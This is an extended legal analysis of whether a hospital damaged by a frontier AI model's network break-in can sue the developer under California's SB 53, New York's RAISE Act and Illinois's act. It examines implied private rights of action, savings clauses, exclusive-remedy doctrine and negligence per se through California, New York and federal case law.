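The hospital's best argument would start with Section 5, which requires courts to construe SB 53 liberally "to effectuate its purposes" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies). The hospital would argue that a penalty of at most $1 million cannot protect the public from the AI-enabled hacking mentioned in the act's findings, and that the legislature could easily have added a sentence ruling out private suits.

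It could also cite an exception that a California appeals court left open in a case about the treatment of farm animals. The court said that if the legislature expressed no intent either way, there is no private right to sue, with the "possible exception" of cases where there are compelling reasons of public policy for one (opinion reproduced on animallaw.info). A statute about risks of mass death would seem to qualify for that exception if any statute does.

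This argument would probably fail. Courts can read a statute's words liberally, for example by treating a vague framework as noncompliant, but it's much harder to use a liberal reading to add a remedy that the drafters left out. The legislature's stated purpose in the findings is also "to create more transparency", which paying the hospital $40 million would serve only indirectly. Lu made a similar public policy appeal when he asked for a remedy that was appropriate and needed, and the court unanimously rejected the test that would have allowed it.

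Since 1988, California's drafters have known that people can't sue under a statute unless the legislature clearly shows that it wants them to. A drafter who wants no private suits therefore doesn't need to mention them. An express ban gives extra protection, but its absence is weak evidence that the legislature wanted to allow private suits. The hospital's most appealing argument relies on that absence, and it wrongly assumes that the legislature must rule out private suits rather than authorize them.

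### New York's three-part test

New York's test looks friendlier. In *Burns Jackson v. Lindner* (1983), two law firms sued transit unions for losses they suffered during an illegal strike, and New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, took up three of the *Cort* factors. It gave them their current form in *Sheehy v. Big Flats* (1989). A plaintiff must show that:

1. the plaintiff belongs to the class for whose particular benefit the legislature passed the statute
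2. a private right of action would promote the legislature's purpose
3. such a right would be consistent with the legislative scheme

The plaintiff must meet all three conditions. Judge Singas (2021), in *Ortiz v Ciox Health LLC*, called the third the most important and wrote that the existence of other ways to enforce a law often decides the case. The Court of Appeals refused to find an implied right to sue in each of the five cases below.

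| Case | Who sued, and why | How the law already dealt with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| *Burns Jackson* (1983) | Law firms that lost money in a transit strike | Penalties on unions, set with regard to what they could pay |
| *Sheehy* (1989) | A minor hurt after buying alcohol | Criminal penalties, and a civil remedy for some other victims |
| *Cruz v. TD Bank* (2013) | Debtors whose protected funds the banks had frozen | A quick court proceeding to settle who owned the money |
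| *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013) | Buyers of a furniture-protection plan that the company ended | Civil penalties that the attorney general could recover |
| *Ortiz* (2021) | A patient overcharged for medical records | Fines, injunctions and a court proceeding to enforce the duty |

*Ortiz* shows how the test works. New York law caps the charge for paper copies of medical records at $0.75 a page. A hospital's contractor billed Vicky Ortiz $1.50 a page, and she paid under protest. Judge Singas agreed that Ortiz belonged to the protected class, because the cap existed to save patients money. The second part of the test was less clear, because the law's larger purpose was to give patients access to their records, and Ortiz already had hers. Still, the threat of lawsuits might discourage future overcharging.

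The third part decided the case. Health officials and the attorney general could seek fines of up to $2,000 per violation, and more in some cases. The attorney general could also seek an injunction at the health commissioner's request, and a patient who couldn't get records because of the price could ask a court to enforce the limit. The year before it set the limit, the legislature had ordered doctors to refund excess charges to Medicare patients, in the next section of the Public Health Law, but it didn't order refunds of excess charges for medical records.

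The third part usually decides whether a private suit is allowed, because most safety statutes meet the first two. Almost any safety law protects someone, and almost any extra threat of a lawsuit deters some violations. In *Sheehy*, the court accepted both points and still refused the claim. The third part is harder to meet because legislatures rarely pass a law without giving somebody the power to enforce it.

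### What naming one enforcer implies

Courts in all three systems therefore reason similarly that if the legislature chose one enforcer, it probably didn't want others. They have good reason to, because a public officer can ignore trivial violations, settle when a company improves, and consider how a case will affect the whole industry, while an injured person has no duty to do any of this. In an earlier case about a school's failure to test a student for scoliosis, the New York Court of Appeals observed that public and private enforcement "do not always harmonize", because they have different motives and may distribute the benefits differently.

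Public enforcement does not necessarily show that the legislature meant to exclude private suits. A legislature might appoint a public enforcer because it fears that victims won't sue, without meaning to stop those who would. It might also stay silent on private suits because neither side had the votes to settle the matter. And if any public penalty were enough to exclude private suits, courts would have little left to decide about whether to infer a right to sue.

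Federal courts have sometimes found an implied right to sue under a statute that the government also enforces. In *Cannon v. University of Chicago* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court let a woman sue two medical schools for sex discrimination, although the government could withdraw federal funds from schools that discriminated. But Congress had written that statute in terms of the people it protected, and had passed it when courts were finding implied rights in similar laws. California and New York passed their AI laws after decades of decisions declining to find such rights. With these laws, the inference that naming the attorney general excludes private suits seems sound, at least for suits brought directly under them.

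### When New York courts disagreed about late wages

Courts can still reach opposite answers under the three-part test. New York's Labor Law requires most employers to pay manual workers every week. Many employers paid every two weeks instead, and workers sued even though they had eventually received all their wages.

In *Vega v. CM and Associates* (2019), one of New York's four regional appeals courts allowed a claim over late pay. The court thought that the Labor Law expressly let workers bring such claims, and that the claim would pass the *Sheehy* test even if the law did not. It reasoned that the weekly pay requirement protected manual workers, that a lawsuit would encourage employers to pay on time, and that private suits fitted a law that already allowed workers to recover unpaid wages.

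Another regional court disagreed in *Grant v. Global Aircraft Dispatch* (2024). It read the express remedy as covering employers who underpay, not those who pay in full every two weeks. It also refused to infer a right to sue, because the state's labor commissioner could already enforce the weekly pay schedule. Its approach was closer to that of the New York Court of Appeals, which had used the same three-part test in 2022 to reject an implied right to sue under a ban on wage kickbacks.

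A worker who earns $1,000 a week but is paid every two weeks receives half of each payment a week late. Under *Vega*, the worker could seek an additional $1,000 for each late payment, or $26,000 a year, for up to six years.

In May 2025, the legislature limited damages to interest on the late wages for employers that pay on a regular schedule at least twice a month. In this example, the interest is about $3 for each late payment. Employers that keep violating the rule after an official order can still owe the full amount. The change also applied to pending lawsuits. The legislature did not say which court had applied the implied-right test correctly, but a limit on damages makes most sense if workers can sue.

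*Vega* helps the hospital a little, because it shows that a New York court may accept private suits alongside public enforcement. But the law in *Vega* gave workers many private remedies, while the RAISE Act contains none.

### The RAISE Act with its clause

The hospital's direct claim in New York conflicts with the no-private-right clause, subdivision 2 of the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026).

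New York courts find an implied right to sue by interpreting the statute and its history, and the legislature has forbidden that interpretation here. The hospital might argue that this ban is only a rule for interpreting the act, and that a court could create the right itself. But a judge who did so would be defying the legislature's stated intent, which is what courts use the implied-right test to determine.

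A better argument relies on section 1424 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which provides that the act's duties do not limit "rights or remedies under existing law". Section 1424 may help the hospital keep a negligence or fraud claim, but it can't create a right to sue for violating the act, because no such right existed before the act.

### The RAISE Act as if it were silent

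Suppose that the legislature had left subdivision 2 out. The hospital would then have to satisfy all three parts of the *Sheehy* test.

The first part would be harder for the hospital than it was for Ortiz. The price limit protected patients who ask for records, an easily identified group. The RAISE Act's findings refer to "protection of the public" and do not mention hospitals or owners of computer networks. Unlike California's findings, they don't list hacking, although the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks. The hospital could argue that a law about disasters especially benefits the people such disasters would hurt. The developer would answer that this describes everyone, and that a $40 million loss isn't the kind of disaster the act defines.

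On the second part, the hospital has a much better argument than Ortiz did. The $2,000 fine in her case was far larger than the overcharge of $0.75 a page, so a private suit would have added little incentive to obey. Here the maximum penalty for a first violation is one fortieth of the hospital's loss, so the threat of a suit for the full loss would give a developer a much stronger reason to run the test.

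But developers write their own frameworks. If breaking a promise could cost $40 million, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise fewer tests, or to describe them so vaguely that nobody could prove a breach. The act requires detail, but developers still have a lot of choice about what they commit to. The Court of Appeals considered a similar side effect in *Haar v. Nationwide* (2019), where it refused to let a doctor sue over a complaint to medical regulators, partly because lawsuits would discourage reporting. The RAISE Act also depends on companies disclosing information, so a court could decide the second part either way.

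The hospital would probably lose on the third. The closest precedent is *Schlessinger*, which also concerned a provision of the General Business Law that let the attorney general recover civil penalties. The court concluded that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the government. The RAISE Act also has a second public enforcer, the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

The legislature's cuts to the RAISE Act's penalties are further evidence against an implied right to sue. In *Burns Jackson*, the court inferred that legislators didn't want unions to face unlimited damages, because the legislature had told officials to consider a union's ability to pay and had refused to enact a harsher punishment. A developer would argue that legislators who cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalty for a first violation to $1 million can't have wanted a $40 million judgment for the same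 violation.

New York's consumer-protection law is a rough equivalent of California's chatbot law. Governor Hochul signed changes to it on March 27, 2026, the same day she signed the RAISE Act amendment. According to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), those changes keep private suits for deceptive practices and leave claims over unfair and abusive practices to the attorney general alone. Because lawmakers were considering who should enforce which rules, it is harder to argue that they forgot to mention injured people in the RAISE Act.

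The hospital's best reply would be that the attorney general has fewer tools here than in the earlier cases. In *Ortiz*, the law provided for injunctions and gave patients limited access to the courts. Section 1427 provides only for a penalty, and an injured person cannot make the attorney general sue. That is a reasonable point about fairness, but *Sheehy* held that judges should not ordinarily expand a remedy because it is narrower than the plaintiff would like, and *Schlessinger* suggests that civil penalties can be enough to show that the legislature had chosen its remedy.

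Subdivision 2 probably changes the result less than it appears to. Without it, the hospital would have had a weak claim that might have survived a year or two of argument and appeals, with some chance of a surprise ruling like *Vega*. Because of subdivision 2, the developer can expect to win quickly.

### The hospital's direct claim

In both states, the developer would ask the judge to dismiss the direct claim at the start of the case. The judge would assume the hospital's allegations were true and decide only whether the statute let the hospital sue. If the judge dismissed the claim and the hospital had no others, it might never see the developer's internal records.

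A lawyer could still include the direct claim in a California lawsuit, because SB 53 has no clause forbidding it and a court might one day accept the public policy argument. But the developer would use the claim to portray the entire lawsuit as an attempt to take over the attorney general's job, which could make the judge more suspicious of the hospital's negligence and fraud claims. New York expressly prohibits the direct claim, so a lawyer there would gain almost nothing by including it.

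## Clauses that preserve other remedies

If a judge dismisses the hospital's direct claim, the hospital can still bring claims under other law, such as negligence and fraud. The developer might argue that SB 53 or the RAISE Act replaced that law for frontier models, so that a civil penalty is the only consequence of skipping a safety test. The California, New York and Illinois statutes each include a sentence that makes this argument hard to win.

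### The sentence and its history

Section 5(c) of the California Legislature's SB 53 makes three promises about the "duties and obligations imposed by this act":

1. They "are cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law".
2. They "shall not be construed to relieve any party from any duties or obligations" that other law imposes.
3. They "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

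Lawyers call the first promise a cumulative-remedy clause because it adds the statute's requirements to those of other law. The third is a savings clause, which preserves rights or remedies that a court might otherwise think the statute had displaced.

New York and Illinois copied the sentence almost exactly. The only real change in New York's version, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), is an added "other" before "duties" in the second promise. Section 30 of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois modeled much of its act on the California and New York acts.

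The wording is older than all three laws and appeared in section 22608 of the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, the vetoed 2024 bill. The draft of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in September 2025 included it in the same place as the final act. New York's original RAISE Act also included it, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1423* (2026), and legislators kept it in 2026 when they removed the attorney general's power to seek an injunction.

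New York's original act also denied a private right of action, as BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) notes. Legislators therefore paired the two clauses from the start and presumably saw no contradiction between them. An injured person could not sue under the act but could still rely on other law.

### Two weaknesses in California's version

Someone who reads only the code chapter on frontier AI could miss California's sentence, because it is in section 5 of SB 53, which is uncodified. That section is part of the act the governor signed but not part of the Business and Professions Code. New York, by contrast, put its version in the General Business Law alongside the developers' duties, and Illinois made its version a numbered section of the new act.

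An uncodified section is still law, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Carter v. California Department of Veterans Affairs* (2006). Section 5(c) is a rule about the act's legal effect, and the hospital doesn't need it to confer a right. A developer might quote *People v. Canty* (2004), in which the same court wrote that statements of intent in an uncodified section do not "determine rights", but that case concerned a statement of purpose in a ballot measure on drug treatment.

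The developer has a better argument from the grammar of section 5(c), whose subject is "duties and obligations". It could argue that its duties don't limit other remedies, but that the penalty section might limit them because it is not a duty. It could add that the legislature knew how to preserve remedies more directly, since the act's section on retaliation against employees makes "the remedies provided by this section" cumulative with those under all other state laws.

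SB 1047 would have closed this gap. Its enforcement section ended with a separate clause: "This section does not limit the application of other laws." SB 53's penalty section has no such clause, and a developer could argue that the omission was deliberate.

That inference seems weak. SB 53 was a new bill with a much shorter enforcement section. SB 1047's enforcement section covered damages, contracts that shifted liability and the corporate structure of developers, so its drafters had more reason to explain how it fitted with other law. The developer's reading would also make the third promise nearly useless. A duty to publish a safety document would hardly limit anyone's right to sue for negligence. The enforcement section is the part of the act most likely to limit that right, but on the developer's reading the promise would not cover it.

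### What each promise does for the hospital

The first promise stops the developer from treating SB 53 as a complete code of conduct. If the developer ran every test in its framework but ignored a customer's warning that the model was breaking into networks, it would still have to answer for that under ordinary negligence law, because its statutory duties add to its duty to take reasonable care.

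The second promise matters most when the developer has complied with SB 53. If its framework never mentioned the network test, skipping the test probably wouldn't violate the act. The developer might argue that the legislature left the choice of tests to companies and that a jury shouldn't second-guess that choice. The second promise counters that argument, so the hospital could still try to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the test. The developer could offer its compliance as evidence of care, but courts generally don't treat compliance with a safety statute as conclusive.

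Under the third promise, the $1 million maximum caps the state's penalty but not the hospital's damages. A $600,000 settlement between the attorney general and the developer wouldn't by itself end the hospital's $40 million negligence claim.

None of these clauses creates a claim. One way to check whether they protect a particular claim is to ask whether the hospital could still sue on it if SB 53 had never passed. If so, the claim is independent of SB 53 and section 5(c) helps to preserve it. Section 5(c) does not preserve a dependent claim, which exists only because of SB 53.

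The hospital's fraud claim would survive this test because a company that lies about a safety test to win a customer can be liable for fraud with or without SB 53. A claim that the developer failed to send an incident report to the Office of Emergency Services would fail, because no other law required that report.

Negligence per se is harder to classify. Without SB 53, the hospital could still sue for negligence, but it would have no violation of the act to use in establishing that the developer was careless. California's version of the rule, section 669 of the Evidence Code, is decades older than the act. The hospital could argue that this rule is part of "existing law" and that section 5(c) preserves its right to use it. The developer would reply that section 669 creates a presumption about proof, which is neither a right nor a remedy. The hospital's argument is reasonable, but section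 5(c) doesn't clearly settle the question.

### Whether "existing law" includes new torts

Suppose that in 2029 a California court makes AI developers strictly liable for break-ins by their agents, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. A developer could argue that the third promise doesn't protect this remedy because it didn't exist when SB 53 became law in September 2025.

The act itself gives some support for that reading. The Legislative Counsel's digest, printed before the text, uses "existing law" to describe the law before SB 53. Legislators can also choose broader words. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 628* (Public.Law, 2014), which covers health-club contracts, preserves any right that a buyer "may have against a seller at common law, by statute, or otherwise". That clause mentions judge-made law and has no word like "existing".

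But the developer's reading would be awkward to apply. A New York court would have to decide whether the relevant date was December 2025, when the governor signed the original RAISE Act; March 2026, when she signed the amendment; or January 2027, when the amended act takes effect. It is simpler to read "existing law" as the law in force when someone sues.

The word "existing" also appears only in the third promise. The first two refer to "other law" without a time limit, so they would still cover a duty that courts recognized in 2029. Even if section 5(c) didn't protect the new tort, it wouldn't forbid it, so the developer would still have to show that SB 53 had displaced the tort.

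The hospital's current claims avoid most of this difficulty. California has had a general negligence statute, section 1714 of the Civil Code, since 1872. A court that found a developer owed a duty of care to a hospital it had never dealt with would be applying that old rule to a new kind of defendant. It would probably treat the duty as existing law on either reading.

### Four ways to write the law

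A legislature writing a safety statute can leave private lawsuits unaddressed, deny a private right of action, preserve other remedies, or forbid people to use the statute in claims under any other law. New York and Illinois both denied a private right of action and included a savings clause, which preserves other remedies.

The table below shows the likely result for the hospital under each approach, leaving aside any special enforcement language.

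| Wording | Example | Suit directly under the statute | Negligence claim that doesn't use the statute | Claim under other law that relies on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | SB 53 if it had no section 5(c) | Probably fails | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| No-private-right clause | RAISE Act if it had no section 1424 | Fails | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| Clause preserving other remedies | SB 53 | Probably fails | Survives | Uncertain, but better for the hospital than silence |
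| Both clauses | RAISE Act and Illinois act | Fails | Survives | Uncertain |
| Ban on use under any other law | California Consumer Privacy Act | Fails unless the statute expressly allows it | Survives | Probably fails |

The no-private-right clause in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) refers to a private right of action "associated with violations of this article", and "associated with" is broader than "under". A developer could argue that the clause therefore covers a negligence case built on a violation. However, the clause only governs how courts read the RAISE Act, and the hospital's right to sue for negligence comes from the common law.

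#### The California Consumer Privacy Act

California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, has a much stronger clause. The act gives people rights over the personal information that businesses collect about them. They can sue over certain data breaches, and public agencies enforce the rest of the act.

Section 1798.150(c) of the Civil Code limits the right to sue under the privacy law to the data breaches described in that section. It also provides that nothing in the privacy law may serve as "the basis for a private right of action under any other law", but it preserves duties imposed by other law or by the federal and state constitutions.

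Courts have mostly applied the restriction as written. In *McCoy v. Alphabet* (2021), an Android user alleged that Google had monitored his use of other companies' apps. A federal judge dismissed his privacy-act claim because he had not alleged the kind of data breach that the act lets people sue over.

*Silver v. Stripe* (2021) is more relevant to the hospital. Customers of online stores sued the payment company Stripe for allegedly collecting their data without proper consent. They relied partly on the Unfair Competition Law, which normally lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of another statute. The federal judge rejected the part of that claim based on the privacy act, because section 1798.150(c) forbids using the act this way.

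The restriction does not remove ordinary tort claims. In *Stasi v. Inmediata Health Group* (2020), people whose medical information had been exposed online sued under the privacy act and also for negligence, which did not depend on the act. A federal judge let both claims proceed.

These are decisions of federal trial courts, so they don't bind California state courts. They also leave some doubt about what counts as a "basis". A plaintiff who uses a privacy violation to establish negligence per se is probably making the statute a basis for the claim. A plaintiff who mentions the violation as one piece of evidence of careless security has a better argument that the statute isn't a basis for the claim.

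If SB 53 contained the same restriction, the hospital could still call experts to testify that a reasonable developer would have tested the model. But it probably could not ask the judge to presume carelessness from the broken promise, and it could not base an unfair-competition claim on the violation.

The California Legislature could have used the privacy act's wording in SB 53 but chose the less restrictive sentence from SB 1047. That is good evidence that it didn't intend a complete ban on using violations in other lawsuits. It isn't conclusive, because the privacy act's drafters were creating a narrow right to sue and wanted to stop people from getting around its limits, but SB 53 gives the hospital no such right.

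### California's exclusive-remedy rule

Even without an express restriction, a California court may treat a statute's remedies as exclusive if the statute creates a right that didn't exist at common law and provides comprehensive and detailed remedies for it. Courts presume that the legislature meant the right and its remedies to go together, so a plaintiff who relies on the right can't seek a remedy outside the statute.

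*Brewer v. Premier Golf Properties* (2008) shows how the rule works. A waitress sued her employer over missed meal and rest breaks and other violations of California's Labor Code, and a jury awarded her punitive damages. An appeals court reversed the punitive damages because the common law had given workers no right to those breaks and the Labor Code already set out what an employer owed for denying them.

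The developer would say that SB 53 is similar. Before the act, no California law required an AI company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The legislature created that duty and chose a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking it.

In *Rojo v. Kliger* (1990), the California Supreme Court explained the limits of the rule. Emma Rojo and Teresa Maloney alleged that their employer, a doctor, had sexually harassed them until they had to leave. They sued without first complaining to the state agency that enforced California's employment discrimination act. The doctor argued that the act provided their only remedy.

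The court disagreed. A clause in the act stated that the act did not repeal other state laws on discrimination, and the court read "law" to include rules made by judges. It concluded that the legislature wanted to add to employees' remedies. The exclusive-remedy rule is used to infer what a legislature intended, so it does not apply when the legislature has expressed a different intention.

*Rojo* also restated an older limit, that when a statute adds a new remedy for a right the common law already protected, the injured person can usually choose between the statutory and common-law remedies.

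Both limits help the hospital. Its rights not to be harmed by another company's carelessness and not to be defrauded are much older than SB 53. Section 5(c) is also broader than the clause in *Rojo* because it isn't confined to laws on one subject. The developer would have trouble even with the first step of its argument, since a two-sentence penalty section is hardly a comprehensive and detailed set of remedies.

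But *Rojo* doesn't support a claim based only on the statute. Rojo and Maloney could rely on the state constitution, which forbids sex discrimination in employment. The hospital likewise needs to rely on negligence law, fraud law or some other source outside SB 53. If its only complaint is that the developer broke SB 53, it must ask the court to find an implied right of action.

### Why federal courts read savings clauses narrowly

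The developer could find more support in two U.S. Supreme Court decisions that gave savings clauses less effect than their words seemed to promise.

In *AT&T v. Central Office Telephone* (1998), a company that bought long-distance service in bulk from AT&T and resold it sued over late service and billing errors, claiming breach of contract and interference with its customer relationships. A jury awarded $13 million, which the trial judge reduced to about $1.15 million.

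Federal law required AT&T to file its prices and terms with a regulator and give every customer the same deal. A reseller wanted better service than the filed terms provided, and relied on a clause in the Communications Act that preserved "remedies now existing at common law or by statute". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–1 for AT&T, holding that the clause preserved only rights consistent with the filing requirement, because Congress could not have meant the act "to destroy itself".

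In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier sued Honda for negligent design after she was badly hurt when her 1987 Accord hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag. Federal regulations at the time required automatic protection, such as airbags, in only some new cars. Congress had written that compliance with a federal safety standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law".

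The court nevertheless ruled against Geier, five to four. The majority thought regulators had deliberately sought a mix of safety devices, introduced gradually. A tort rule requiring airbags in all similar cars would have defeated that plan. The savings clause showed that Congress expected some tort suits to continue, but it didn't protect suits that conflicted with the federal rule.

A developer could try to use the same reasoning. SB 53 lets companies write their own frameworks, so they will choose different tests. The developer would argue that juries would defeat the legislature's flexible approach if they decided which tests every developer must run.

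This analogy is flawed because both federal cases concerned whether federal law displaced state law, while SB 53 and California's negligence law come from the same state. The U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state claim that conflicts with it must give way. The California legislature, however, can keep both SB 53 and negligence claims, and a court only has to decide whether it intended to. A clause stating that the act does not limit other remedies is direct evidence of that intent.

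California courts also presume that a statute does not change the common law unless the legislature expressly says so, a rule the state supreme court stated in *I.E. Associates v. Safeco Title Insurance* (1985). SB 53 does not expressly replace negligence law, and section 5(c) suggests that the legislature meant to preserve it.

The hospital's case involves little conflict anyway. The developer promised to run the network test, so SB 53 already required it, and a negligence judgment for skipping the test would reinforce that requirement. The analogy with *Geier* is somewhat better for a developer that never promised the test, but the U.S. Supreme Court has since limited *Geier*. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a suit over a minivan with a lap-only seat belt, even though federal rules let the manufacturer choose that type. The manufacturer's choice did not block the suit because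 preserving that choice was not an important aim of the rule.

Some of the federal reasoning carries over. A court in any system will hesitate to let a general savings clause cancel a specific rule in the same statute. SB 53 lets developers remove details from their published documents when necessary to protect cybersecurity. If the hospital sued because the developer had properly left out a description of its network defenses, the developer could reasonably argue that section 5(c) wasn't meant to make that permission worthless.

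The federal cases would matter much more if Congress passed its own frontier AI law. A court would then have to decide whether the hospital's negligence claim conflicted with federal law, and *Geier* would apply directly. SB 53's section 5(c) could not save a conflicting claim, because a state legislature cannot preserve a remedy that federal law displaces.

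## Does attorney-general-only enforcement rule out tort use?

The savings clauses keep the hospital's negligence and fraud claims alive, but they don't clearly settle whether the hospital can use a violation of SB 53 to win them. The developer's main argument for keeping the violation out of the case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The legislature gave enforcement of SB 53 to one officer, the attorney general.
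2. That choice excludes every other enforcer.
3. A negligence claim that rests on a violation is enforcement by another name.
4. The hospital therefore can't bring such a claim.

The first premise is true of the civil penalty. The second is probably right about direct suits, since a California court is unlikely to infer a private right of action under SB 53. But a rule about who may sue under one statute doesn't limit what a plaintiff may prove in a suit under other law. The developer's argument therefore depends on the third premise, and courts disagree about it.

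### Suits that enforce a statute under another name

The developer's best authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Federal law limits what drug companies may charge certain hospitals and clinics that treat the poor, and each company signs a standard contract with the government agreeing to the limits. Santa Clara County, which ran several of these facilities, accused Astra and eight other companies of overcharging. The county conceded that the pricing law gave it no right to sue, so it sued for breach of the contracts, arguing that they existed for its benefit.

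A federal appeals court allowed the suit, partly because such suits would spread the burden of enforcement. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Ginsburg wrote that the contracts had no negotiable terms and only repeated the companies' statutory duties, so the county's case was "in essence a suit to enforce the statute itself". She also worried that thousands of facilities suing separately would produce conflicting rulings. Congress had also restricted disclosure of the price data the facilities would need to prove an overcharge, which suggests that it didn't expect them to sue. A developer could make the same argument about SB 53's incident reports, which the public can't obtain.

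But the county's claim rested entirely on the statute. Without the pricing law there would have been no price limit, no contract and no overcharge. Ginsburg stressed that the county had not alleged a breach of any "independent substantive obligation". The hospital alleges that a company carelessly released a dangerous product that damaged the hospital's computers, and people could bring that kind of claim long before SB 53. If the hospital had bought access to the model under a contract promising the network test, it would also have an independent contract claim.

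The Supreme Court also took no position on fraud claims by states over false price reports under a connected program, Medicaid drug rebates. The county had pointed out that the federal government once supported states' right to bring those claims.

Some courts have extended the reasoning to negligence. In *In re SuperValu* (2019), hackers had stolen payment-card data from a grocery chain, and a customer argued that the Federal Trade Commission Act gave the chain a duty to protect it. A federal appeals court refused to find a duty in the act because Congress had left enforcement to the commission alone. The court also thought that Illinois negligence law imposed no such duty. But the same year, a federal judge in Georgia let victims of the Equifax data breach plead negligence per se under the same act.

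### How a statute sets a standard without creating a claim

California's courts have long separated the right to sue from the standard of care. In *Clinkscales v. Carver*, Traynor (1943) wrote for a California Supreme Court majority that upheld a verdict against a driver who had run a stop sign and killed Richard Clinkscales. The driver may not have committed an offense, because the county had never properly adopted the ordinance behind the sign.

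Traynor agreed that a statute with only criminal penalties creates no civil liability. But the family was suing for negligence, and the traffic rules mattered because they described what a careful driver does. Traynor wrote that a legislative rule becomes the civil standard "only because the court accepts it".

Traffic law is a serious problem for the developer's third premise. Private people can't prosecute drivers for running stop signs, yet crash victims routinely rely on traffic laws in negligence cases. If exclusive public enforcement kept a violation out of a tort case, negligence per se would hardly exist, because a plaintiff who could sue under the statute itself would seldom need it. The developer could reply that the legislature chose the word "only" in SB 53 more deliberately than it left private enforcement out of a traffic code. That reply has some force, but "only" limits who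 can seek the statute's penalty, which the hospital isn't asking for.

The Restatements of Torts draw the same line. Under section 286 of the second Restatement, a court may adopt a statute's requirements as the standard of care if the statute aims, at least in part, to protect:

- a class of people that includes the plaintiff
- the particular interest that the defendant harmed
- that interest against the kind of harm that occurred
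- that interest against the particular hazard that caused the harm

Section 14 of the third Restatement sets out a shorter, firmer rule, under which a person who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute is designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. Neither section requires a private right of action.

Section 874A of the second Restatement instead addresses when a court may create a remedy to make a statute effective. The California Supreme Court refused to apply that test in *Lu*, the dispute over a card dealer's tips. California judges won't create a remedy to strengthen a statute, but they can still use the statute to decide whether a defendant took reasonable care. A developer might cite *Lu* as a rejection of tort claims that involve statutes, but that reading is too broad.

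### Why the farmer lost

In the California case most useful to both sides, a farmer named Dan Ciabattari defaulted on two loans on which he owed more than $4.4 million. A 1987 federal law required lenders in the federal Farm Credit System to restructure a distressed loan if that would cost them no more than foreclosing. Ciabattari alleged that his lenders rejected his proposals without following the law's procedures, then took his land through foreclosure.

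Most federal courts had held that borrowers couldn't sue under the 1987 law, so Ciabattari sued for negligence in a California court. He relied on section 669 of the Evidence Code, the state's version of negligence per se. In *Sierra-Bay Federal Land Bank Ass'n v. Superior Court*, the appeals court ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case (Sparks, 1991).

The court didn't object to using a statute that lacks a private right of action. Sparks cited a 1967 decision, *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell*, in which a patient injured by a drug argued that the manufacturer had broken federal rules on safety investigations. The manufacturer objected that Congress had given patients no right to sue. The *Toole* court allowed the evidence because the patient was suing for negligence and only borrowing the federal standard. Sparks explained that "the tort of negligence, and not the violation of the statute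 itself" entitles such a plaintiff to damages.

Ciabattari had no separate tort claim that the statute could support. Without the federal law, his complaint alleged only that he had borrowed money, failed to repay it and lost the collateral, and California law allows lenders to foreclose in that situation. The court concluded that he was suing for the violation of the federal law itself.

The hospital, by contrast, would at least have a recognizable negligence claim without SB 53, but it would still have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care. Sparks wrote that a statute can sometimes impose a duty where the common law had none. Other California decisions are stricter. In *California Service Station Association v. American Home Assurance* (1998), an appeals court required a plaintiff to have a viable negligence claim before using section 669. On that view, the hospital would have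 to show that an AI developer has a duty under ordinary tort law to a network owner it has never dealt with.

### The requirements that may matter more

Section 669 creates a presumption that a defendant was careless if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused death or injury to a person or property, the injury resulted from the kind of occurrence the statute was designed to prevent, and the victim belonged to the class the statute was meant to protect. A judge decides the last two conditions as questions of law, so a developer could defeat the presumption before a jury heard any evidence.

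Ciabattari failed here too. Congress had passed the 1987 law mainly to rescue the lending system, and Sparks considered distressed farmers only incidental beneficiaries. Sparks also noted that nearly all section 669 cases involve safety rules, such as those for hotel pools, fire exits and guardrails.

The developer would describe SB 53 as a disclosure law that benefits the public in general. The hospital could answer that the act's purpose is safety, citing the California Assembly committee's analysis, which describes transparency in the bill "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". The hospital could add that the act requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them.

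The hospital would have a harder time showing that its injury is the kind the legislature meant to prevent, because its loss is far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. It could argue that a test designed to prevent huge cyberattacks also prevents smaller ones, just as a guardrail protects workers from broken ankles as well as from death, and a court might accept that. But the developer could win on these points even if every victim in California had a right to enforce SB 53, so they are probably more likely to defeat the presumption than the attorney general's exclusive enforcement power is.

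### What *Moradi-Shalal* and *Lu* left open

The developer would rely on *Moradi-Shalal* and *Lu* for its second premise, because in both cases the California Supreme Court refused to infer a private right of action under a law with a public enforcer. But both times the court expressly left room for common-law claims.

In *Moradi-Shalal*, the court ended private suits under the Unfair Practices Act but wrote that judges could still award damages against insurers on traditional theories such as fraud and infliction of emotional distress. In *Lu*, it quoted that passage and saw no apparent reason why a worker couldn't sue for conversion, the tort of taking someone else's property. *Action and remedies, California* (Borel, 2014) reproduces the passage, which also cites section 3523 of the Civil Code: "For every wrong there is a remedy". These statements would make little sense if naming a public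 enforcer excluded tort claims over the same conduct.

In *Jordan v. Allstate* (2007), a homeowner sued her insurer for handling a claim in bad faith. Her expert relied partly on insurance rules that private people couldn't enforce under *Moradi-Shalal*. An appeals court allowed this because she was suing for bad faith and the rules helped to show that the insurer had acted unreasonably.

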